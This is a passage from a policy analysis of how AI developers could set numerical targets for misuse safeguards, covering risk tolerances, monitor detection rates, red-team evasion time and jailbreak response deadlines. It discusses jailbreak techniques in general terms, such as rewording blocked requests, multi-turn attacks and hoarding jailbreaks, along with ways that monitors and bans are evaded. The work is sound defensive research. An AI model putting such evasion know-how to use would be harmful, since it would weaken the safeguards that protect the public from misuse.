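The scenarios also don't quite match the tier, which concerns a model that attacks autonomously. In the ransomware scenario, the model only has to improve an existing criminal operation, and a model below the tier might be able to do that. If so, sending unverified users to the weaker model would leave some of the risk. METR recognises this gap and suggests developers could add tiers based on uplift.

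Deadlines would have to vary between scenarios as well. A developer that spots an espionage campaign halfway through can still limit the loss by banning the account. A ban achieves almost nothing once an attacker has released a worm, so the developer would have to detect the attacker while the worm was still being built. METR lists late bans among the limitations developers should consider when setting their safety margins.

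METR warns that its mitigations may not be sufficient for their tiers, and it allows developers to estimate risk in words instead of numbers. The missing target in its sample document matters because the document fairly represents what a developer could write while following the Code.

### Acceptable risk without a number

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines a "critical capability level" for cyber misuse. A model reaches this level if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This definition is closer to actual risk than METR's eight-hour challenges, but harder to measure. The company uses "alert thresholds" to signal that a model may be nearing the level, but the framework gives no values for them.

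When a model reaches the level, Google DeepMind staff assess the residual risk and write a safety case, and an internal governance body decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company considers safeguards adequate if the added likelihood of harm has been "reduced to an acceptable level". It doesn't say how much added likelihood is acceptable, and it acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

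Google's staff may consider the effectiveness of the safeguards, the size of the deployment, the consequences of misuse, and how often people have attempted such misuse before. These are most of the variables that a calculated target needs. If attempts are common, for example, the safeguards have to be stronger. Staff may also consider the safeguards on rival models, so a competitor's weak protections can lower the standard for Google's.

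Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gave, as an example of good evidence, a test result suggesting that risk was substantially lower than it would be without safeguards. A developer could compare that reduction directly with a required one. Version 3.1 instead uses a result suggesting that attackers "are unlikely to be able to circumvent safeguards", which is easier to test but gives less information about how much harm remains. Security also became slightly stricter in version 3.1, moving from level 2 on RAND's scale to a "2+" that adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

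Google has already had to apply the framework. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's finding that it "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the cyber level. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate parts on how much cyber misuse its safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks. Such reports give outsiders more evidence than a framework does, but thezvi complains that he had no way to judge what some of the scores meant. He also quotes the shorter model card, in which red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". Google evidently has some internal pass marks, but readers can't tell from that phrase what they are.

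The rest of the industry describes its methods in more detail than its standards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares six member companies' cyber thresholds and finds that they mostly describe models that let unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks and models that attack without human help. The frameworks generally have no thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups, which the Forum accepts may be able to do the most harm. A developer whose safeguard passes tests against novices may therefore still know little about the worst cases.

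The Forum's chapter on assessing mitigations rightly requires developers to verify that safeguards reduce risk to acceptable levels under realistic conditions. It recommends testing with requests the model should refuse, requests that call for a cautious answer, and requests it should fully answer. Testers should repeat these prompts, combine them with jailbreaks, and spread them over several turns. Red-teamers should know cybersecurity well enough to disguise a request in technical terms, and should attack the system in the form customers will use.

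The Forum suggests tracking detector accuracy, trends in attack complexity, and the success rate of interventions after release. It gives no target for any of them, and the first and third could mislead. If one session in 100,000 is malicious, a detector that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate. If a monitor detects 40 of 100 campaigns and staff stop 38 of those, the success rate of interventions is 95%, even though 62 campaigns go ahead. An objective should instead measure the share of all campaigns that are stopped, which in this example is 38%.

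The Frontier Model Forum argues that the final decision on how much risk is acceptable needs input from policymakers, security experts and others outside the companies. That is reasonable, since the public bears most of the damage. But the EU Code leaves the decision to the provider, subject to the regulator's review, and so neither the companies nor the regulator has yet set a number for acceptable risk.

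### Fines in California and audits in Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and apply mitigations, and then to follow it. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The statute sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A risk tolerance would also need a maximum acceptable probability for such an incident, which the statute does not set.

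The law makes a developer's promises enforceable but does not ensure that they are adequate. A developer that promised to catch 90% of attack campaigns and caught 70% would be in breach, but one that promised "best-effort" filtering and caught 20% might not be, because a prosecutor would have to prove that it could have tried harder. A developer may also change its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it could publicly lower a target that it was about to miss.

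Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor can look for a failure before it causes harm, whereas a prosecutor usually acts after something has gone wrong. But if auditors compare a company's conduct with its published framework, they depend on the framework's wording. Given METR's cyber entry, an auditor could confirm that the company checks identities, runs a monitor and bans users, but could not tell whether the monitor catches enough attackers.

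### Do penalties discourage precise targets?

These laws give a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, because a company that publishes a precise target can break the law by missing it, sometimes through bad luck alone. Suppose a monitor's true detection rate is 95%, the company publishes 95% as its target, and an auditor runs 100 simulated campaigns each year. In about 38% of years, the monitor will by chance catch fewer than 95 of them.

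The company can solve that problem without being vague by publishing a target of 90%, since the same monitor would score below that in only about 1% of years. The framework also has to state the pass rule, because an auditor might require 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%. That test would allow no more than four misses in 100, and the same monitor would fail it 56% of the time. A company that fears unfair penalties therefore has good reason to specify more, including the sample size and the burden of proof.

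The fines are also unlikely to be the main cause of the vagueness. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and version 3.1 in April 2026, after it did. Neither version has a numerical target for deployed safeguards. A $1 million penalty is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, unless a court counts every missed campaign as a separate violation. It is unclear how a court would count breaches of a percentage target. The company may worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits from victims.

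Security is a better reason to keep some details of how safeguards work private. For example, an attacker who knows that a monitor acts on the second flag can stop after the first. But knowing that a company aims to stop 90% of campaigns helps an attacker very little. SB 53 allows companies to redact their frameworks to protect security and trade secrets, so they can hide their methods and still publish their targets.

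Auditors can check whether a company follows its procedures even if it has set no precise targets for its safeguards. They can check that testers spent the promised hours, that the right committee approved a release, or that staff reviewed flags within a day. Such checks can expose a company that ignores its own procedures. thezvi considers the major developers' practical decisions reasonable so far, but warns that overall judgements without firm commitments fail completely if a company is only pretending to care about safety. Procedural audits have the same weakness, because a company can follow every step and still approve safeguards that don't work. Auditing whether safeguards work well enough requires a written definition of "enough".

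Not every detail behind that figure has to be public. Under the Code, providers report to the AI Office on each model's risks and mitigations before release, and METR's specimen commits the developer to sending these reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them. A company could give regulators and auditors the full test design and publish only the target, the unit it counts and whether the company met it. The public would have to trust the auditor about the rest. Precise targets still need a minimum standard, because a company could publish a lax target of 20%, meet it every year and pass every audit. To prevent that, a regulator would have to review the threat model behind the number as well as the test results.

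## Deriving a detection target from a model of cyberattacks

To review the threat model behind a target, a regulator needs that model to include numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which comes mostly from SaferAI, provides numbers for nine kinds of cyberattack. It tries to estimate the harm that an AI model of a given capability would cause without safeguards, an estimate the threshold-pairing proposal lacked.

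### How the risk model works

Murray and colleagues define each of their nine scenarios by its attacker, target and method. They grade attackers on a RAND scale that runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Two scenarios are ransomware attacks on small and large companies, and two are sabotage of small and large power utilities. The others are invoice fraud by phishing, data theft with purchased passwords, phishing by criminals who resell stolen logins, attacks that overload a company's online services, and espionage against a weapons manufacturer.

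In every scenario, the expected harm per year is the product of four quantities:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access or stealing data. They include a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. An attacker therefore has to succeed at every step, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of succeeding at each step, given success at the earlier ones.

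The published example is a ransomware gang of about ten people that breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched web software, copies their data and then encrypts it. Murray and colleagues first estimate how much harm such gangs do without AI. They start from some 700 groups and individuals that rent ransomware from its makers, and narrow these down to about ten gangs of this kind, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. They estimated the number of attacks each gang attempts a year in three ways, got 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. If 6.4% of attempts succeed and each success does about $0.8 million of damage, the ten gangs cause $102 million of damage a year. About four-fifths of this is the cost of recovery, and the rest is ransom.

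They check these figures by scaling the estimate up to all such attackers, which implies about $600 million in ransoms a year. That is not far from the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. But twice as many attempts with half the chance of success would give the same total, so the check can't confirm either the number of attempts or the success rate.

Murray and colleagues connect the quantities in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that feed into it. A computer then draws random values from the experts' ranges and calculates the yearly harm for each draw, repeating this 100,000 times in the ransomware scenario. This gives a range of outcomes and their probabilities.

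### From benchmark scores to added harm

The network also includes scores on two benchmarks as key risk indicators. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty. For each quantity that AI might change, they chose one of the benchmarks and asked experts what the quantity would be if attackers had an AI model that could complete every task in that benchmark up to a given difficulty.

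Some of these links are weak. Murray and colleagues linked Cybench to a gang's success at extorting payment because the benchmark's cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well the gang could encrypt files. They concede that neither benchmark is a good guide to ransom negotiations.

Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part in a Delphi survey, a method Campos and colleagues had recommended, and nine accepted. In each round, each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of difficulty, making 50 estimates. For each one, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their level of confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and revised them.

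Because this took so much work, the nine experts covered only ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five specialists, such as a malware analyst, and asked one human expert to check for implausible values.

The human experts often disagreed about criminals rather than AI. Some thought the main barrier to joining the ransomware trade was being accepted by a group that makes ransomware. LockBit, once the most active such group, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code that anyone can download, and a benchmark score can't show which view is right.

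In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, also propose Bayesian networks, with phishing as their example. They would combine benchmarks with red-teaming and evidence about attackers, and update the network as new evidence arrives. The additional evidence is useful for phishing because neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people. They also consider AI tools that protect against phishing, whereas Murray and colleagues assume that defences stay the same. Jackson and colleagues deliberately do not propose a definitive threshold, so a developer would still have to derive its own target.

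### The estimates and their spread

The AI models of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by amateurs had the largest relative increase, because the simulated experts thought AI could already help research victims and write personalised emails.

The estimates fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts predicted that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the worst outcomes from the average. These two decreases deserve little weight, because a narrower range isn't evidence that AI makes attackers less dangerous.

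Murray and colleagues publish the simulated experts' figures in detail for ransomware against small companies. This table compares the simulated experts' most likely values with the baseline. The combined rows are simple products of those values.

| | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that masters both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
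| Gaining access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| The five remaining steps combined | 47% | 51% | 52% |
| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.95 million |
| Harm per year | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

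By this rough calculation, late-2025 AI adds about $160 million of harm a year in this one scenario. The increase comes from several rows combined. Small improvements at each step multiply into a much higher chance of success, and slightly more gangs make slightly more attempts.

Murray and colleagues warn that combining most likely values in this way is statistically unsound. In their full simulation, the total yearly harm with late-2025 AI has a 5% chance of being below $9 million and a 5% chance of being above $1.7 billion, about 200 times as much.

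Even that range may be too low. The human experts who estimated the same scenario expected much larger increases in harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The two groups gave similar probabilities for the attack steps, but the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of gangs. The AI in the middle column, which completes about half of Cybench and an eighth of BountyBench, is also out of date because developers have since released much stronger models.

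### Where safeguards would enter

All these figures assume that attackers have full use of the AI model. Murray and colleagues leave safeguards out because they think determined attackers can usually get the help they want, since jailbreaks still work on leading models. They suggest adding safeguards later as a multiplier equal to the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access.

That multiplier should apply only to the harm that AI adds. Suppose safeguards kept out 90% of gangs. The added $160 million would fall to $16 million, and including the $102 million of damage that gangs cause without any AI brings the total to about $118 million. Multiplying the whole $260 million by 10% would give $26 million, far less than the damage gangs cause without AI.

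A single multiplier also doesn't suit monitoring, which catches attackers after they have started using the model. The value of catching them depends on how much help they have already received. In the table, much of AI's benefit comes from the early steps of gaining access and running malicious code. If a gang were banned after those steps, its chance of success would already have risen from 6.4% to 8.6%, so the ban would prevent only about half of the full rise to 11%.

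### A worked detection target

The following example turns this kind of estimate into a target for monitoring. Its inputs are all illustrative and don't come from SaferAI's results.

Suppose that criminals run 200 AI-assisted ransomware campaigns a year, each against one company. The AI model raises each campaign's chance of success from 5% to 15%, and each success causes $10 million of damage. The developer will tolerate at most $50 million of added harm a year.

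Without safeguards, the model adds 200 × 10% × $10 million, or $200 million of harm a year. To reduce this to $50 million, the developer must stop 75% of campaigns before the model's help takes effect. The criminals it stops may carry on without AI and succeed 5% of the time, but the model doesn't cause that harm.

Detecting a campaign doesn't always stop it. A reviewer may dismiss a correct alarm, or a banned criminal may open another account. If only 80% of detections end the campaign, the monitor must detect about 94% of campaigns (75% ÷ 80%) to stop 75% of them.

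If 5% of campaigns also use a jailbreak that prevents the monitor from detecting them, as in the earlier example, the monitor must detect about 99% of the remaining 95%.

The general formula, with *H* for the added harm without safeguards, *T* for the tolerance, *a* for the share of detections that end the campaign in time, and *e* for the share of campaigns that the monitor can't see, is

required detection rate = (1 − *T*/*H*) / (*a*(1 − *e*)).

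A 99% target is hard to meet and hard to prove, since proving it takes about 299 simulated campaigns without a miss. Improving the response to alarms may be easier. If 95% of detections, instead of 80%, ended the campaign, the monitor would have to detect only 83% of the campaigns it can see, and 17 simulated campaigns without a miss would be enough to support that claim. The developer would also need evidence for the 95% figure, which it could get by sending its reviewers alarms from staged campaigns and measuring how quickly the accounts closed.

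### When no detection rate is enough

The required detection rate rises quickly with the number of campaigns:

| Campaigns per year | Added harm without safeguards | Share to stop | Detection rate needed on campaigns the monitor can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $50 million | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | $100 million | 50% | 66% |
| 150 | $150 million | 67% | 88% |
| 200 | $200 million | 75% | 99% |
| 400 | $400 million | 87.5% | Impossible (115%) |

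Even a perfect detector would stop only 76% of campaigns in this example, because 5% are invisible to it and a fifth of those it detects continue anyway. With 400 campaigns, the developer has to stop 87.5%, so it must restrict who can use the model or what the model can do.

By the same arithmetic, identity checks combined with a perfect detector would have to reduce the 400 campaigns to about 208. Alternatively, the developer could offer most customers a weaker model that raises the chance of success to about 10% instead of 15%. Since no detector is perfect, either restriction would have to be somewhat stricter.

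AI might also cause campaigns that would not otherwise have happened. If 50 of the original 200 campaigns are new, the model adds their whole 15% chance of success, not just the increase from 5%. The added harm is then $225 million, and the developer must stop 78% of campaigns, slightly more than a perfect detector could stop. This is why Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers separately from their chance of success.

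Campaigns can also have many victims. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a single month in early 2025. If a monitor had caught that criminal after the tenth victim, the developer could have counted the campaign as detected but would have prevented at most seven attacks. An objective for such campaigns should count the victims protected as well as the campaigns detected.

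### Attackers who switch to open-weight models

The example assumes that a criminal who loses access to the model goes back to working without AI. Many could instead switch to an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone can download and run. Users can remove such a model's guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out, and its developer can't monitor copies running on other people's computers.

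The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months.

A lag in months can be converted into a rough gap in capability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 AISI estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the leaders can complete tasks about a third to just over half as long. That may be enough for much of a ransomware attack, although task length is not a direct measure of a gang's chance of success.

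To see how substitution changes the target, suppose an open-weight model would raise the criminals' chance of success to 11%, compared with 15% for the closed model. The other inputs are unchanged, including the 200 campaigns a year.

| Blocked criminals who switch | Their average chance of success once blocked | Harm the closed model adds | Share to stop | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
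| None | 5% | $200 million | 75% | 99% |
| Half | 8% | $140 million | 64% | 85% |
| All | 11% | $80 million | 37.5% | 49% |

If everyone switches, the closed model accounts only for the increase from 11% to 15%. Its developer can meet the same tolerance with about half the detection rate. But each campaign it stops prevents less harm, $0.4 million on average rather than $1 million. Stopping 75% of campaigns would prevent $60 million of damage a year instead of $150 million.

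Lowering the target doesn't reduce the harm to victims. Even if the developer stopped all 200 campaigns, criminals using open-weight models would still cause $120 million more damage than without AI. A 49% detection rate is enough if the tolerance covers only the harm that the developer's own model adds, but if it covers harm from all AI models, this developer's monitor can't meet it alone. The developer needs to state which comparison it is making, because otherwise the lower figure would look like an improvement in safety.

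The benefit of blocking is also temporary. Suppose open-weight models give criminals no help at first, but one catches up with the closed model after five months and every blocked criminal switches to it. Stopping 75% of campaigns would then prevent about $63 million of damage in the first year, all of it in those five months. The delay still gives companies time to repair their software. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI warns that the shrinking lag between closed and open-weight models leaves defenders less time to prepare for new types of attack.

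A writer at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, goes further and argues that governments are right to think they can no longer keep powerful offensive capabilities away from malicious actors. That is probably true of what open-weight models can already do, but it is a weaker argument against blocking access to the newest closed models. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps in capability from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A developer of a model that strong should set its target as if blocked criminals had no equal alternative, and lower the target only when tests show that they have one.

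### Is it better to ask experts directly?

One objection to SaferAI's method is that the benchmarks and attack steps add little. Developers could instead show cybersecurity experts everything known about a new AI model and ask how much damage it would cause in a year. Experts who have seen a model at work know far more about it than they could learn from its Cybench score.

They might also consider effects that the multiplication leaves out. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence. Some critics also distrust the agreement that narrow questions produce. Experts who agree about every step but disagree about total damage must disagree with how the organisers combined the steps, and that disagreement isn't visible in the final figure.

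SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and they cite older studies in which splitting up a question led to better estimates. When people estimate total damage directly, they may be imagining different attacks, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree about AI or about the scenario. Estimating each part separately also shows where the risk comes from, which helps defenders decide what to fix.

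But the researchers concede that combining the answers may cancel the benefit of asking narrow questions. They also agree that relying on two benchmarks is a major limitation. They have not compared their method with direct estimates, but they would like to use both and check one against the other.

A direct estimate of the added harm would work just as well for calculating the percentage in a safeguard target. The 75% in the worked example depends only on the $200 million of added harm and the $50 million tolerance, so it would be the same if experts had estimated the $200 million directly. A developer needs the separate estimates to work out what happens if the number of campaigns doubles, how early a monitor must act, or how much a criminal loses by switching models. A direct estimate is probably best used to check the total, especially since multiplying the separate estimates leaves out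 how criminals and companies would react.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the worked example shows why, since the choice of experts alone could decide the target. If simulated experts put the added harm at $20 million, the developer would need no monitoring, but if human experts put it at $200 million, the developer would have to stop 75% of campaigns. The gap between the two groups in SaferAI's comparison was about as wide.

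Such estimates can show that a plan won't work, but they can't justify choosing a detection target of 75% over one of 90%. In the worked example, even perfect detection would not be enough if the model added more than about $208 million a year in harm. To decide whether monitoring could be enough, experts only have to agree on whether the added harm would be above or below that figure.

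## A safety case that turns red-team effort into annual risk

A detection rate is a natural target for a monitor, but it suits a filter less well, because an attacker can keep rewording a blocked request until one version gets through. A good filter still slows the attacker down. If getting past it takes longer than the model's help would save, the attacker gains nothing by using the model. A developer can therefore set a target for *evasion time*, the extra time attackers must spend to get past the safeguards.

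*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which Clymer and colleagues published in May 2025, connects evasion time to expected harm per year. AISI worked on it with MIT, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and the research training programme MATS. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the aim as finding measures of safeguards on which a developer can set thresholds for a given level of risk. In the example, a hypothetical developer's AI assistant could help novices make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

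### AISI's five steps

The safety case builds on AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, which recommend a five-step process. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom. It then lists the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they work, and plans regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and writes down why.

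AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* divides safeguards into three types. *System safeguards*, such as refusal training, stop people who have access to the model from getting harmful help. *Access safeguards*, such as account bans, keep attackers away from the model. *Maintenance safeguards*, such as rapid fixes for new jailbreaks, keep the other two types working. For evidence, AISI recommends red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks, with third parties running the tests or checking the results. An accompanying template turns these recommendations into questions for developers.

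For the first step, AISI suggests converting a usage policy into a requirement, so that a rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent such use. No developer could meet this requirement if it meant preventing every such use, since AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Clymer and colleagues instead require that the risk the assistant adds stay below a threshold, so some attackers may get through if there are few enough of them.

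### How the developer measures evasion time

The developer starts by collecting harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need at each stage of an attempt, in realistic proportions. If some requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can replace them with safer ones, but it has to show that the replacements are a fair test, for example by training the model to refuse both equally thoroughly. The staff who build the safeguards don't see the requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to the test.

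Two groups of red-teamers then try to get the requests answered. Contractors receive a wage and a bonus for success, while participants in a public bounty programme earn money only for the requests they get answered. None of them should own shares in the company, because shareholders could profit from letting a weak safeguard pass. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than their peers, in case they have stopped trying.

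Graders score each answer from 0 to 1 by how helpful it is compared with the unguarded model's answer. Testers learn their score, can resubmit, and may attempt the requests in any order. They have at least as many resources and as much information about the safeguards as a novice attacker would. Clymer and colleagues intend these advantages to make the test harder on the safeguards than attacks by real novices would be.

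The result is a curve of requests answered against time spent on evasion. It might rise slowly while a tester looks for a jailbreak, then steeply until the developer fixes the flaw. A tester with a working jailbreak could get through the whole list before a daily fix arrived, but the experts in the example judge that a novice couldn't use more than three answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore applies fixes after every three answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

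Similar measurements are already in use. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), red-teamers reported how long they took to develop each jailbreak. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

The developer tests account bans separately, because testing every safeguard at once is often impractical. Hired testers can't use illegal ways of avoiding bans, so experts adjust the result to account for them. The developer then combines the two measurements. Suppose an attacker needs 270 answers and spends 66 days finding jailbreaks. If the attacker is banned about once every ten answers and loses two days each time, bans add 54 days, for a total evasion time of 120 days. If replacing an account takes only half a day, the total falls to about 80 days.

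### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues use an *uplift model* to convert evasion time into harm. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (*a*), the damage per success (*D*), and how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The last estimate is a probability distribution, *f*(*t*), because some attackers give up after a few weeks and others persist for a year.

The model also needs curves that give an attacker's chance of success after *t* days of work. There is one for attackers without AI, *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*), one for attackers with an unguarded model, *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*t*), and one for attackers who face safeguards, *p*<sub>post</sub>(*t*). For any of these curves, the expected harm per year is

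*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The harm that the deployed model adds is *R*<sub>post</sub> − *R*<sub>none</sub>. In the published paper, the formula for *R*<sub>none</sub> contains *p*<sub>pre</sub> instead of *p*<sub>none</sub>. This must be a misprint, since it contradicts the paper's definitions and would make the added harm negative whenever safeguards delay attackers at all.

Experts estimate the first two curves, using the results of capability tests for the second. The third follows from the red-team results. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day and needs *E*(*r*) days of evasion to get *r* requests answered, then

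*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

In this calculation, safeguards delay an attacker's progress but don't otherwise change it. An attacker who makes three requests a day takes 90 days to make 270 requests on an unguarded model. If evading safeguards adds 120 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 210 as they would have had on day 90 without safeguards. The delay reduces harm because many attackers will have given up by then.

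### A worked filtering target

As an illustration, suppose novices make 20 attempts a year and each success would cause $100 million of damage. An attempt takes 300 days without AI and 90 days with an unguarded model, and an attacker who persists that long has a 10% chance of success. How long attackers are willing to continue follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, so the share still trying after *t* days is e^(−*t*/60). The developer will tolerate $2 million of added harm a year.

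If every attacker persisted, the expected harm would be 20 × 10% × $100 million, or $200 million a year. Multiplying this by the share who persist gives the following results:

| | Days needed | Attackers who persist | Harm per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 300 | 0.7% | $1.35 million | – |
| Unguarded model | 90 | 22% | $44.6 million | $43.3 million |
| 120 days of evasion | 210 | 3.0% | $6.04 million | $4.7 million |
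| 155 days of evasion | 245 | 1.7% | $3.37 million | $2.0 million |

Safeguards that cost attackers 120 days remove 89% of the added harm, but they still leave more than twice the tolerance. The developer needs about 155 days. With *M* for the harm if everyone persisted, *B* for the harm without AI, *T* for the tolerance and *m* for the mean willingness in days, the general formula for this simple case is

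required evasion time = *m* ln(*M* / (*T* + *B*)) − days needed with an unguarded model.

A mitigation objective might then require safeguards to delay a novice by at least 155 days over the 270 requests. Better filters, faster fixes and stricter bans can all add to this delay.

In this example, the unguarded model saves a novice 210 days. If evasion takes longer than that, working without AI is quicker. Clymer and colleagues note that a developer needs no quantitative model when evasion clearly takes longer than the time the model would save an attacker. A developer could therefore aim for an evasion time of 210 days instead of 155 and avoid estimating the number of attackers, their patience or the damage.

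### Which estimates matter most

The required evasion time responds very differently to different inputs:

| Change to the example | Required evasion time |
|---|---|
| None | 155 days |
| Mean willingness of 30 days | 48 days |
| Mean willingness of 120 days | 196 days |
| Twice as many attempts, with or without AI | 177 days |
| Ten times as many attempts, with or without AI | 202 days |
| Half the damage per success | 127 days |
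| Attempts, damage and mean willingness all doubled | 206 days |
| Novices can't succeed at all without AI | 186 days |

The target depends far more on attackers' patience than on their number. Halving their mean willingness to keep trying cuts the target by more than two-thirds, while a tenfold increase in attempts raises it by less than a third. Unfortunately, experts have little evidence for estimating how long would-be mass murderers persist.

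Pessimistic assumptions push the target towards 210 days, which is another reason to use the time saved as the target. But that simpler approach works only if novices could eventually succeed without AI. If they couldn't, the model would still be useful to them however long it took to evade the safeguards, and the developer would again have to estimate how soon they give up.

Measures outside the model can also lower the target. Clymer and colleagues mention hardening critical infrastructure, which would reduce an attacker's chance of success or the damage from an attack. In the example, halving the damage per successful attack saves the developer 28 days.

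The average evasion time can be high even when safeguards have serious weaknesses. Suppose half of the attackers find a jailbreak quickly and lose only 20 days, while the other half would need 220 days and so work without AI. The average is still 120 days, but the added harm is about $15 million a year instead of $4.7 million. The objective should therefore specify how many testers must take the full time, for example nine out of ten.

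Proving before release that safeguards meet such a target is also hard, because few developers can delay a launch for 155 days while a test finishes. If ten testers each worked for 30 days without finding a jailbreak, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the average search takes at least 100 days, assuming a constant rate of discovery. A developer that released the model on that evidence would be extrapolating. Clymer and colleagues recommend that red-teaming continue throughout deployment, with some testers spending months on the search.

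### How quickly the developer must respond

A new universal jailbreak can suddenly reduce evasion time to almost nothing. To deal with this, Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer deploys the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, keeps testing while the model is in use, and takes no more than one month to correct a deployment that is too risky. It can do so by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

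To check the deadline, they simulate attackers who begin at random times and a universal jailbreak that appears while some are partway through. Attackers still need time to finish their work after the jailbreak appears, so in their example the annual risk takes about three months to cross the threshold, and a response within one month is fast enough. They call the one-month deadline arbitrary and say that the right period depends on the threat.

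The worked example needs a faster response. Suppose the developer starts with 155 days of evasion time, and a jailbreak then removes all of it until a fix fully restores it. If attackers progress steadily towards their goal, the jailbreak causes this much extra harm:

| Time until the fix | Extra expected harm |
|---|---|
| One week | $0.5 million |
| One month | $2.7 million |
| Three months | $11.6 million |

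If one such jailbreak occurred each year and took a month to fix, the added harm would rise to about $4.7 million, above the $2 million tolerance. About two-thirds of the extra harm comes after the fix, because attackers keep the progress they have made. A developer that expects occasional jailbreaks must therefore launch with more evasion time than the basic calculation requires, or respond within days and still keep some margin.

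The one-month deadline also starts only when the developer identifies the excess risk. If attackers use a jailbreak secretly for two months before anyone notices, a one-month response means three months of exposure. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that patient attackers may gain more by saving a jailbreak for a stronger model if models are improving quickly and the jailbreak is likely to keep working. Observed attacks would then make safeguards look stronger than they are.

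That argument applies better to organised groups than to novices, who are less likely to plan for future models. Someone who waits also risks losing the jailbreak if a red-teamer finds and reports it first. The argument is still a good reason to pay testers well for disclosing what they find, and not to treat a quiet month as evidence that evasion is difficult.

### From claims to evidence

The safety case arranges all this into a tree of claims. The top claim is that the assistant doesn't increase risk above the threshold through a given class of misuse. Three claims support it: only one pathway in that class could push the risk over the threshold, the safeguards and policies keep the risk from that pathway below the threshold, and the safeguards will stay in place as long as the model does.

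Most of the detail supports the second claim. The developer argues that the requests are representative, the testers are more capable than novice attackers, and the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. It also argues that the uplift model doesn't understate the current risk, and that a sudden failure of the safeguards wouldn't push the risk over the threshold within a month.

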